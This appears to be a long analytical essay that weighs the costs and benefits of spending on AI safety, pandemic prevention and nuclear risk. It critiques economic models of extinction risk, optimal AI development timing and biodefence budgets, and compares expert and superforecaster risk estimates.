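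Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing each assumption at random from its range. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. It was zero in runs where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk to 0.1% is enough on its own to make the best budget zero, and so is making spending a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

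### A problem with the yearly figures

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. Jones estimates that eliminating all of the removable risk would be worth only 60% of a year's GDP.

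The most likely explanation is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts ten years of safety spending as if people gave up the money for only one year. Correcting this reduces the baseline answer from 15.8% to zero, because even the first dollars spent return less than they cost. On the assumed curve, early spending removes risk at a rate of about 0.35 percentage points per year's worth of GDP. A reduction of that size costs $85,000 per person and is worth about $35,000.

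The 1.8% example has a similar problem if the 1.8% is taken as a yearly share. The $1,000 per person is the total for the whole period, so spread over ten years it is $33 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of GDP. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reported that Jones's modelling supports spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but the model does not support that figure once it includes the full cost.

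Safety spending could still be worthwhile, because the baseline is very pessimistic about what early spending can do. It assumes that spending a full year's GDP, or $28 trillion, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. On that curve, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley propose for AI would lower the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, less than a tenth of the reduction needed to break even on their cautious inputs. A field that receives very little money probably has more effective projects than that, but neither paper offers evidence that it does.

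The assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk has the least evidence. The VSL is based on decades of wage studies, and surveys of AI researchers at least give a range of opinion about the risk. For effectiveness, Jones says only that the 0.01 figure "seems plausible", and the simulations draw from nearly every possible value. The average across those runs therefore mostly reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs.

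In *A.I. & Economic Growth*, a talk to a business association, Jones (2025) called a $100 billion investment easy to justify. That is about $300 per person, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the investment pays for itself by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the investment has to eliminate about 1/330 of it.

### Paying for safety and slowing AI down

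All of these calculations assume that safety spending doesn't change when AI arrives, so the only cost is the money. A rule that slows AI down would also delay any gains in wealth or health that AI would bring, and a cost-benefit analysis counts what people lose by waiting. It counts that loss even if the delay does nothing to reduce the risk.

Delaying AI's benefits could cause many deaths. Suppose that 1% of Americans die each year and that advanced AI would halve the rate. Each year of delay would then lead to the deaths of an extra 0.5% of the population. Because agencies value every death the same, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.5 percentage points for the expected lives saved to offset the lives lost. Shulman and Thornley hope for a reduction that large from their whole $400 billion package. The required reduction would be smaller if agencies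 counted years of life instead, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old.

Some policies would pay for safety research but could also delay AI's benefits. Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, and spending the revenue on safety research. Gilson reports that Jones sees the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because it expects the others to. The tax would also make AI more expensive to develop, so an analysis of it would have to account for any delay in AI's benefits.

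### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had already asked whether people should develop a dangerous AI at all. Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The usual VSL implies that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is then worth doing, because it raises consumption by 10%, while the 1% risk of death is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

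How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Under log utility, doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold, having accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, each doubling of income adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. People should then stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. With a risk aversion of 3, they should accept only 2%.

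The answer also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from another year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain, so people should not start using AI even under log utility. Jones describes both risk figures as made up.

A second version of the model has a single risk at the start and lets AI also save lives. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

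| Risk aversion | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI makes income unlimited at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones later summarised the results for a risk aversion of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but that fits only the higher value. More importantly, the results differ for wealth and health. For people with a risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited income is not worth a large risk of extinction, because they already have most of the benefits money can bring. But people care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or AI, so a large enough cut in ordinary deaths can outweigh a substantial risk of extinction.

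Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. When Jones lowered the discount rate in the version with unlimited income, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from about 30% to 91%, because many future people would also live longer.

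The model's assumptions about AI are generous. No large rich country has sustained 10% growth for decades, and nobody has shown that AI will halve the death rate. Jones cautioned that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations (SIEPR, 2024). The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion. They compare an economy growing at 1.75% a year with an AI-run economy growing at 30%. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, they find that developing the AI is worthwhile only if the immediate extinction risk is below 0.28%. Under log utility, the limit is about 45%.

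Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because they place a higher value on life. The limits they report imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which being alive is no better than being dead. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses a ratio of six, in line with government practice. Changing only this ratio to six in their model raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, so the stricter figure does not follow from the values that agencies use.

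Growiec and Prettner also leave any lives that AI might save out of their main calculation, though they acknowledge that counting them would favour going ahead. They point out that extinction could also come long after AI takes over, which counts against going ahead, and they treat these later risks separately. If extinction is certain to happen eventually, the gamble is worth taking in their central case only if extinction comes at least 196 years after AI takes over.

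Growiec and Prettner's best-known figure is that, under log utility, people would be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This isn't a budget, because it assumes the spending is certain to work. It also assumes an economy that grows by 30% a year, which would make up for an eightfold loss of consumption in about seven years. The figure therefore doesn't show that the world spends far too little on AI safety, though Growiec and Prettner may well be right about that.

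### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the fullest case that delay costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and compares developing AI to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, developing it raises life expectancy when

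$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may still be better than launching immediately, because researchers can use the time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety work saves more people from catastrophe than would die of other causes during the year. The table gives some of the model's optimal waiting times, calculated without discounting.

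| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls by 10% of itself each year | Risk falls by half each year | Risk falls by 90% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch at once | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

These waiting times depend on an assumption that overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. In reality, deaths are concentrated later in life, so fewer people would die during a short wait than the model implies. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, using today's death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly a decade.

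Discounting also favours waiting in this version of the model, because most of the extra years of life are far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If the risk is 50% and safety work makes no progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. But if AI also makes life much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because people would rather have the improvement sooner.

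Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can learn more from the finished system than from its weaker predecessors. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan requires companies and governments to be willing to stop when the system is most valuable to them.

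The paper makes no policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

### Objections to counting only present lives

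Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for speed and called that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, even though it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a complicated question and gives no overall verdict.

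Another exchange about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerned whether societies should make decisions by counting only people alive today. The defence was that societies usually take an even narrower view, since voters and governments give little weight to people in the distant future or even to foreigners alive today. This fairly describes US cost-benefit analysis. Anyone who accepts Shulman and Thornley's decision to count only present people when it supports safety spending should also accept it when it weighs against delaying AI.

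But the standard method does not fully support the 97% figure, which comes from adding up years of life, so that a life of 1,400 years counts 35 times as much as one of 40. An agency that used the VSL would count deaths instead. It would also want evidence that superintelligence could extend life that much, just as it would want evidence that a safety programme reduces risk.

The totals also hide disagreements about who should bear the risk. Bostrom notes that old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. Jones similarly finds that people with low incomes would accept more risk in return for growth. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company executives who are unusually willing to take risks. A company can gain from moving first while most of the people it endangers have no say in the decision.

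### When speed, delay or spending does best

Launching AI immediately is best when the risk is already low, or when safety work is making little progress and AI would greatly extend people's lives. If AI's main benefit is extra income, people with a risk aversion of 2 or more should accept a risk of only a few per cent. Above that level, waiting is better than launching if the wait makes the system safer. How long to wait depends on how fast the risk is falling, and estimates of the best wait are fragile. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's earlier model to include pauses. He added a correction in August 2025, after finding that a coding error had hidden cases in which some pause was best.

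Safety spending is simpler to evaluate than a pause because it need not delay AI. It is justified if the risk it removes is worth at least what it costs, whether or not a pause is also justified. It can even bring AI's benefits forward. In Bostrom's model, with an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year and 3.9 years if it falls by half. If more money could speed up safety research that much, people who want AI's benefits soon would also have a reason to pay for it.

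## What does the calculation say about engineered pandemics?

Pandemic prevention is easier to evaluate than AI safety because analysts can count how often diseases have killed millions of people. Many protections against an engineered pathogen would also work against a natural one. If the benefits against natural pandemics alone cover the cost, a government can justify the spending without estimating the chance of human extinction.

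### Another pandemic like COVID-19

Shulman and Thornley make this argument in a footnote. They assume that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, which is a 1% risk each year, and that it costs the US $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 0.8%, is then worth

$$\$16 \text{ trillion} \times 0.002 = \$32 \text{ billion a year}$$

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers published the $16 trillion estimate in October 2020. Their *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* divides it into four losses.

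| Loss to the US | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output, 2020 to 2030 | $7.6 trillion | official forecasts from before and during the pandemic |
| Early deaths | $4.4 trillion | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | about 1.1 million survivors, each losing 35% of $7 million |
| Anxiety and depression | $1.6 trillion | 79 million adults, each losing a fifth of a $100,000 year |

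The total has proved more accurate than its two parts. The first figure is too high because the economy recovered faster than the forecasters expected in July 2020. The second is too low because the US has recorded more than 1.2 million COVID-19 deaths. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per life, those deaths alone come to $17 trillion.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would give a smaller loss, since about 79% of the deaths in Cutler and Summers's data were among people aged 65 or over. If the victims lost ten years each on average, the 1.2 million deaths would be valued at about $6 trillion, based on the HHS figure of $611,000 per year of life and a 3% discount rate. Adding the illness and mental health losses, but not lost output, brings the total to $10.5 trillion. The same 0.2-point cut in risk would then be worth $21 billion a year instead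 of $32 billion.

But the calculation leaves out pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated severe epidemics and estimated that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year worldwide. The past century gives a similar average if one scales the 1918 flu's 50 million deaths up to today's population and adds about 20 million for COVID-19, though modern medicine would presumably prevent many deaths from a flu like that of 1918. The American share, about 4%, would be 100,000 deaths a year, compared with the roughly 12,000 implied by the calculation for COVID-sized pandemics. Preventing those 100,000 deaths would be worth $700 billion a year even at $7 million each.

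### What the protection costs

The biological part of Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $30 billion a year, only slightly less than its benefit of $32 billion. The package would have to prevent nearly a fifth of COVID-sized pandemics to cover its cost through those alone.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of a fifth "seems easily achievable", but they don't derive it from evidence about the measures. Some outside estimates are encouraging. The World Bank estimated that bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. If that is right, the US could pay the full cost worldwide and still get benefits worth more than nine times what it spent. Airfinity, a commercial forecasting firm, ran 150,000 simulations and found that fast vaccines and other preparations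 could cut the risk of a comparable pandemic by as much as 71% (reported by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2023). That figure is a model's best case, so it is weaker support than it looks.

*The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) estimates that more testing and contact tracing would return at least 30 times its cost. But that estimate was for spending during a pandemic, and a standing programme has to pay its staff through decades without one.

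Shulman and Thornley's budget covers better protective equipment and vaccines for the most dangerous virus families within its biodefence request, without pricing them separately. It does price the Nucleic Acid Observatory separately. The observatory would monitor water for genetic sequences that are becoming exponentially more common, so it could detect a previously unknown pathogen, whereas most existing tests detect only known ones.

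Shulman and Thornley budget for the largest version. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium (2021) also priced two smaller ones in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*. The last column below shows how much each version would have to reduce the yearly risk of a COVID-sized pandemic to cover its cost over ten years.

| Version | Setup | Yearly running cost | Break-even cut |
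|---|---|---|---|
| Ports of entry and 378 river basins | $0.76 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.005pp |
| Also 314 cities and 450 airports | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.02pp |
| 2,264 watersheds, 1,521 towns and 900 airports | $18.4 billion | $10.4 billion | 0.08pp |

Moving from the middle version to the largest adds $8.7 billion a year, so the extra sites would have to prevent another 5% of COVID-sized pandemics. That seems unlikely, since these sites are in smaller towns and on more remote rivers, and a fast-spreading disease would soon reach a big city or an airport. With the middle version, the biological package costs about $21 billion a year and needs to prevent 13% of such pandemics rather than 19%. The consortium describes its cost estimates as back-of-the-envelope and expects costs to fall with the price of sequencing. Detection is also useful only if somebody acts on the warning.

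### How likely is the worst case?

The historical record covers natural pandemics and perhaps a few laboratory accidents, so it can't provide a frequency for pathogens that people design to kill. Experts disagree about the risk from these pathogens. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records gave nearly identical median estimates of catastrophic risk from natural pathogens, at 0.85% and 1% respectively. The generalists gave lower estimates than the specialists for most other catastrophic and extinction risks from biology.

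Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried three ways of estimating the chance that a biological weapon or accident causes human extinction:

- The survey model uses an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, whose median participant gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100.
- The laboratory model begins with a risk assessment of American research on dangerous pathogens. Allowing for deliberate misuse and for research in other countries gives a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 leads to extinction, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.
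- The power-law model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In the terrorism data, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. Extending that line to 5 billion deaths, and assuming that a tenth of such attacks end in extinction, gives a little over one chance in a million each year.

They estimate that a century of better health systems would cost $250 billion. They assume that this would cut ordinary biological attacks by 20% but extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would design a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

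| Model | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, all future generations | Cost per life-year, discounted at 1% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $770 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $500,000 |

The highest risk estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. If all future generations count, this range hardly matters, because even the highest cost estimate, $1,600 per year of life, is low. With discounting, which removes nearly all the weight of distant generations, whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which risk estimate is used. Only the survey model, the least rigorous of the three, then gives a cost below the $100,000 that American health economists often accept for a year of life. The power-law results would also fall below the HHS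 value of $611,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the spending is worthwhile for present people if the risk of extinction is above 0.0001 a year, or about 1% a century. Their results imply a much lower threshold, between 0.015% and 0.026% a century at $100,000 per life-year, so they may have written "a year" when they meant "a century".

More importantly, they leave natural pandemics out of the comparison, even though the World Bank's 20% figure was about pandemics in general. If the $250 billion prevented a fifth of one COVID-sized pandemic over the century, it would save about 4 million lives worldwide. At ten years per life, that is 40 million life-years, for around $6,250 each before discounting. This benefit alone would justify the programme under all three models, including those in which preventing extinction is poor value for people alive today.

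### Forecasts with and without AI

Newer forecasts concern smaller events, which makes them easier to fit into a cost-benefit analysis. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts by 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist "superforecasters" of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but a test in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model already had.

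That doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because solving written problems is different from doing laboratory work. A later trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. About 5% of the AI group finished the three main tasks, compared with 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey defined the event slightly more broadly, also counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

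The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first round of that survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. With protections against misuse of AI models, restrictions on openly releasing the most advanced models, and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. These safeguards would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year.

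### What the safeguards would be worth

The value of that reduction depends on how many people such an epidemic kills. The forecast covers any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so the average death toll is higher than that. The table covers three possible death tolls, with 4% of the victims assumed to be American and each American death valued at $14.2 million.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths prevented a year, worldwide | American deaths prevented | Yearly value to the US |
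|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 850 | 34 | $0.5 billion |
| 2.5 million | 21,250 | 850 | $12 billion |
| 20 million | 170,000 | 6,800 | $97 billion |

These benefits count only deaths, and they arise only if AI gives non-experts this ability. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, the expected benefits are a fifth as large. The survey didn't estimate what the safeguards would cost. Screening orders would probably be cheap, but keeping advanced models closed would impose costs on everyone who uses open ones. Assuming the minimum of 100,000 deaths, the safeguards are worth having only if they cost the US less than $0.5 billion a year.

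The 2.5 million figure is the average death toll that *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses for epidemics started by one person or a very small group. Righetti estimates that, if nobody adds safeguards, AI able to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning could raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. He puts the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year and values each at $8.75 million, or about $100 billion a year in total.

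A US agency would get a much smaller number, because the deaths are worldwide. Counting only Americans, at 4% of the 12,000 deaths, leaves 480, worth about $7 billion at $14.2 million each. But the 12,000 figure is probably too low. It is the difference between the medians of two sets of simulations, and a few very bad outcomes raise the mean above the median. Multiplying the 0.85-percentage-point rise by 2.5 million deaths gives 21,250, as in the table. Righetti's ranges are also very wide. With the AI help, his 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%. His 11 reviewers gave somewhat lower median estimates, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

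Even for these smaller events, much of the expected harm comes from the deadliest cases. Righetti found that most sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### COVID-sized and catastrophic benefits together

A yearly calculation can show how much of the case for the $30 billion biological package depends on catastrophes rather than smaller pandemics. A 1% risk of a $16 trillion pandemic is an expected loss of $160 billion a year. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would cost Americans about $1,280 trillion. At Ord's estimate of about 0.03% a year for engineered pandemics, the expected loss from such a catastrophe is $385 billion a year. Catastrophes then account for about 70% of the combined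 expected loss, and the package covers its cost if it reduces both risks by 5.5%.

The power-law model gives a much lower chance of 5 billion deaths from a biological attack or war, about 0.002% a year. With that estimate, the expected loss from catastrophes is only $24 billion, or 13% of the total. The package then has to reduce both risks by 16%.

Both versions assume that the same measures work equally well against both kinds of pandemic, which is doubtful. Vaccines prepared for known virus families might fail against a pathogen designed to evade them, while protective equipment and wastewater monitoring depend less on knowing the pathogen in advance. If the package cuts ordinary risk by 20% and extreme risk by 1%, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, its annual benefit is $32 billion from reducing the risk of COVID-sized pandemics and about $4 billion from reducing the risk of catastrophes,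 even with Ord's higher risk estimate. COVID-sized pandemics would then account for nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

Some measures, such as better funding for the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, would do almost nothing about natural disease but could matter a great deal for the worst cases. In 2017 that office had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Raising its budget to $80 million, as Ord recommends, would pay for itself if it removed about 1/5,000 of the catastrophic risk, using Ord's estimate of that risk, or about 1/300 using the power-law estimate.

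## Which assumptions could overturn the result?

Diseases like COVID-19 justify much of the proposed pandemic spending, even if people disagree about the risk from engineered pathogens. The case for spending on nuclear and AI risks lacks a similar fallback. Neither nuclear war nor AI has killed billions of people, so estimates of those risks rely on judgement, which a sceptic can reject without disputing the arithmetic.

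### Where the risk estimates come from

AI accounts for more than half of the 1.85% risk per decade that Shulman and Thornley use. Ord gives AI a 50% chance of matching human abilities by 2120 and puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% if it does, which together give his 10% risk from AI for the century. Shulman and Thornley also cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk above 10% by 2070, and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose median answer was 5%. They admit that in an earlier survey researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

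Halving Ord's AI figure to match the survey lowers the total only to about 1.3% a decade, because nuclear war and pandemics make up the rest. The timing of the risk could matter more. Shulman and Thornley spread it evenly over the century, but the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AI to outperform most professionals at desk work by 2050. If all of Ord's 10% AI risk came before 2050, the risk from AI alone would be about 4% a decade.

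Shulman and Thornley's estimate for nuclear war is around 3% for the century, a little below Ord's 5%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, but that forecast would count a war in which three countries detonated ten weapons each, which would presumably kill far fewer than 5 billion people.

### What lower estimates do to the ratio

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war and biological risks. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

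In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths lies between that and extinction. If the risk is the same every year until 2100, the experts' answers imply that the chance of 5 billion deaths is between 0.8% and 2.8% per decade. The superforecasters' answers imply a chance between 0.13% and 1.2%.

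The table applies these figures to the $400 billion package, on the assumption that the package always removes 5.4% of the risk, equivalent to a cut of 0.1 percentage points from 1.85%. The cautious inputs are $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, and the current inputs are $14.2 million and 3%.

| Source of the estimate | Risk per decade | Benefit-cost ratio, cautious inputs | Benefit-cost ratio, current inputs | Share of risk to remove to break even, current inputs |
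|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 1.85% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.1% |
| Tournament experts, upper limit | 2.8% | 2.5 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| Tournament experts, lower limit | 0.8% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.6% |
| Superforecasters, upper limit | 1.2% | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters, lower limit | 0.13% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 16% |

Low risk forecasts can overturn the result. With the superforecasters' lower limit, the package fails the cost-benefit test on both sets of inputs unless it is far more effective than Shulman and Thornley's cautious case assumes. It would pass if it still cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but that would mean eliminating more than three-quarters of the risk.

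A government can average the estimates, weighted by how much it trusts each one, instead of deciding which group is right. On the current inputs, the package passes if officials give Ord's figures a 15% chance of being right and the superforecasters' lower limit the other 85%. On the cautious inputs, they would need to give Ord's figures a 59% chance.

### Can anyone tell which forecasters are right?

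Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although the tournament rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

Track records haven't settled it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on 38 short-range questions with what happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

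The Olympiad miss is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines for AI. It is weaker evidence against their views on whether capable AI would kill people, since someone can expect rapid progress and still think the danger is small. The superforecasters also raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 between summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8.

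*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Part of this 170-fold gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe. The worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1% when asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, which is close to Shulman and Thornley's threshold. The sceptics' 1% works out at 0.13% a decade, the same as the lowest row of the table.

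The newest forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected expert estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
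| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Over the ten years from mid-2026, these medians imply a risk of roughly 0.3% if progress is slow and 2% if it is rapid. The rapid figure is about twice what Ord's estimate implies for AI, though the threshold here is much lower than 5 billion deaths. The median expert also attributed two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid. Only about 3% of Shulman and Thornley's itemised budget goes to AI, so anyone who expects rapid progress should probably want a different package, whatever they think of the total.

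### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who work on existential risk routinely overestimate it. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) criticizes Ord's 3% estimate of existential risk from engineered pandemics because Ord never explains in detail how research on dangerous pathogens would lead to a risk that high. Thorstad adds that disease has rarely wiped out a mammal species, and that a state that wanted a doomsday pathogen as a deterrent would find it very hard to make one. He also says that most experts doubt that biotechnology will let people engineer radically new and catastrophic pathogens.

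The last claim is the weakest because it relies on a few expert groups, and a commenter on the post objected that these groups' views don't show what most experts think. The other claims are reasonable, but they are mainly evidence against human extinction. A pathogen that killed two in three people would not cause extinction, but it would still be a global catastrophe on Shulman and Thornley's definition.

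Some of Thorstad's best-known arguments don't apply to this calculation. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, a podcast interview, he describes two mistakes in longtermist estimates: confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time, and ignoring the background risk that remains after a policy has worked. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. Surviving this century then gives it only about four more centuries on average, so a longtermist who credits a safety programme with millions of years of future lives has counted far too many. *Is there actually a standard or convincing response*, a forum post about these arguments, notes that the mistakes concern estimates of the future population. Shulman and Thornley count almost nobody from later centuries, so Thorstad's point is, if anything, a reason to prefer their method.

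Thorstad's complaint about evidence does apply here. He describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which risks that scientists can measure, such as asteroids, turn out to be small, and concern shifts to risks that nobody can measure. He says extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a 17% chance of global catastrophe in a century is certainly a large claim. A fair response is to lower the risk estimates. With the current inputs, the package would still break even if Ord's total were nearly five times too high, but with the cautious inputs that margin falls to 1.6 times.

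### Would the money reduce the risk?

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. No one has measured the reduction, but there are at least two ways to estimate it better.

Researchers can ask experts to estimate a risk with and without precautions, as the survey on AI and biology did for epidemics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that if governments and companies add no new precautions, 18 of the 24 have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If governments and companies make what the paper calls pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the experts thought only five would stay above 10%, though none would fall below 5%.

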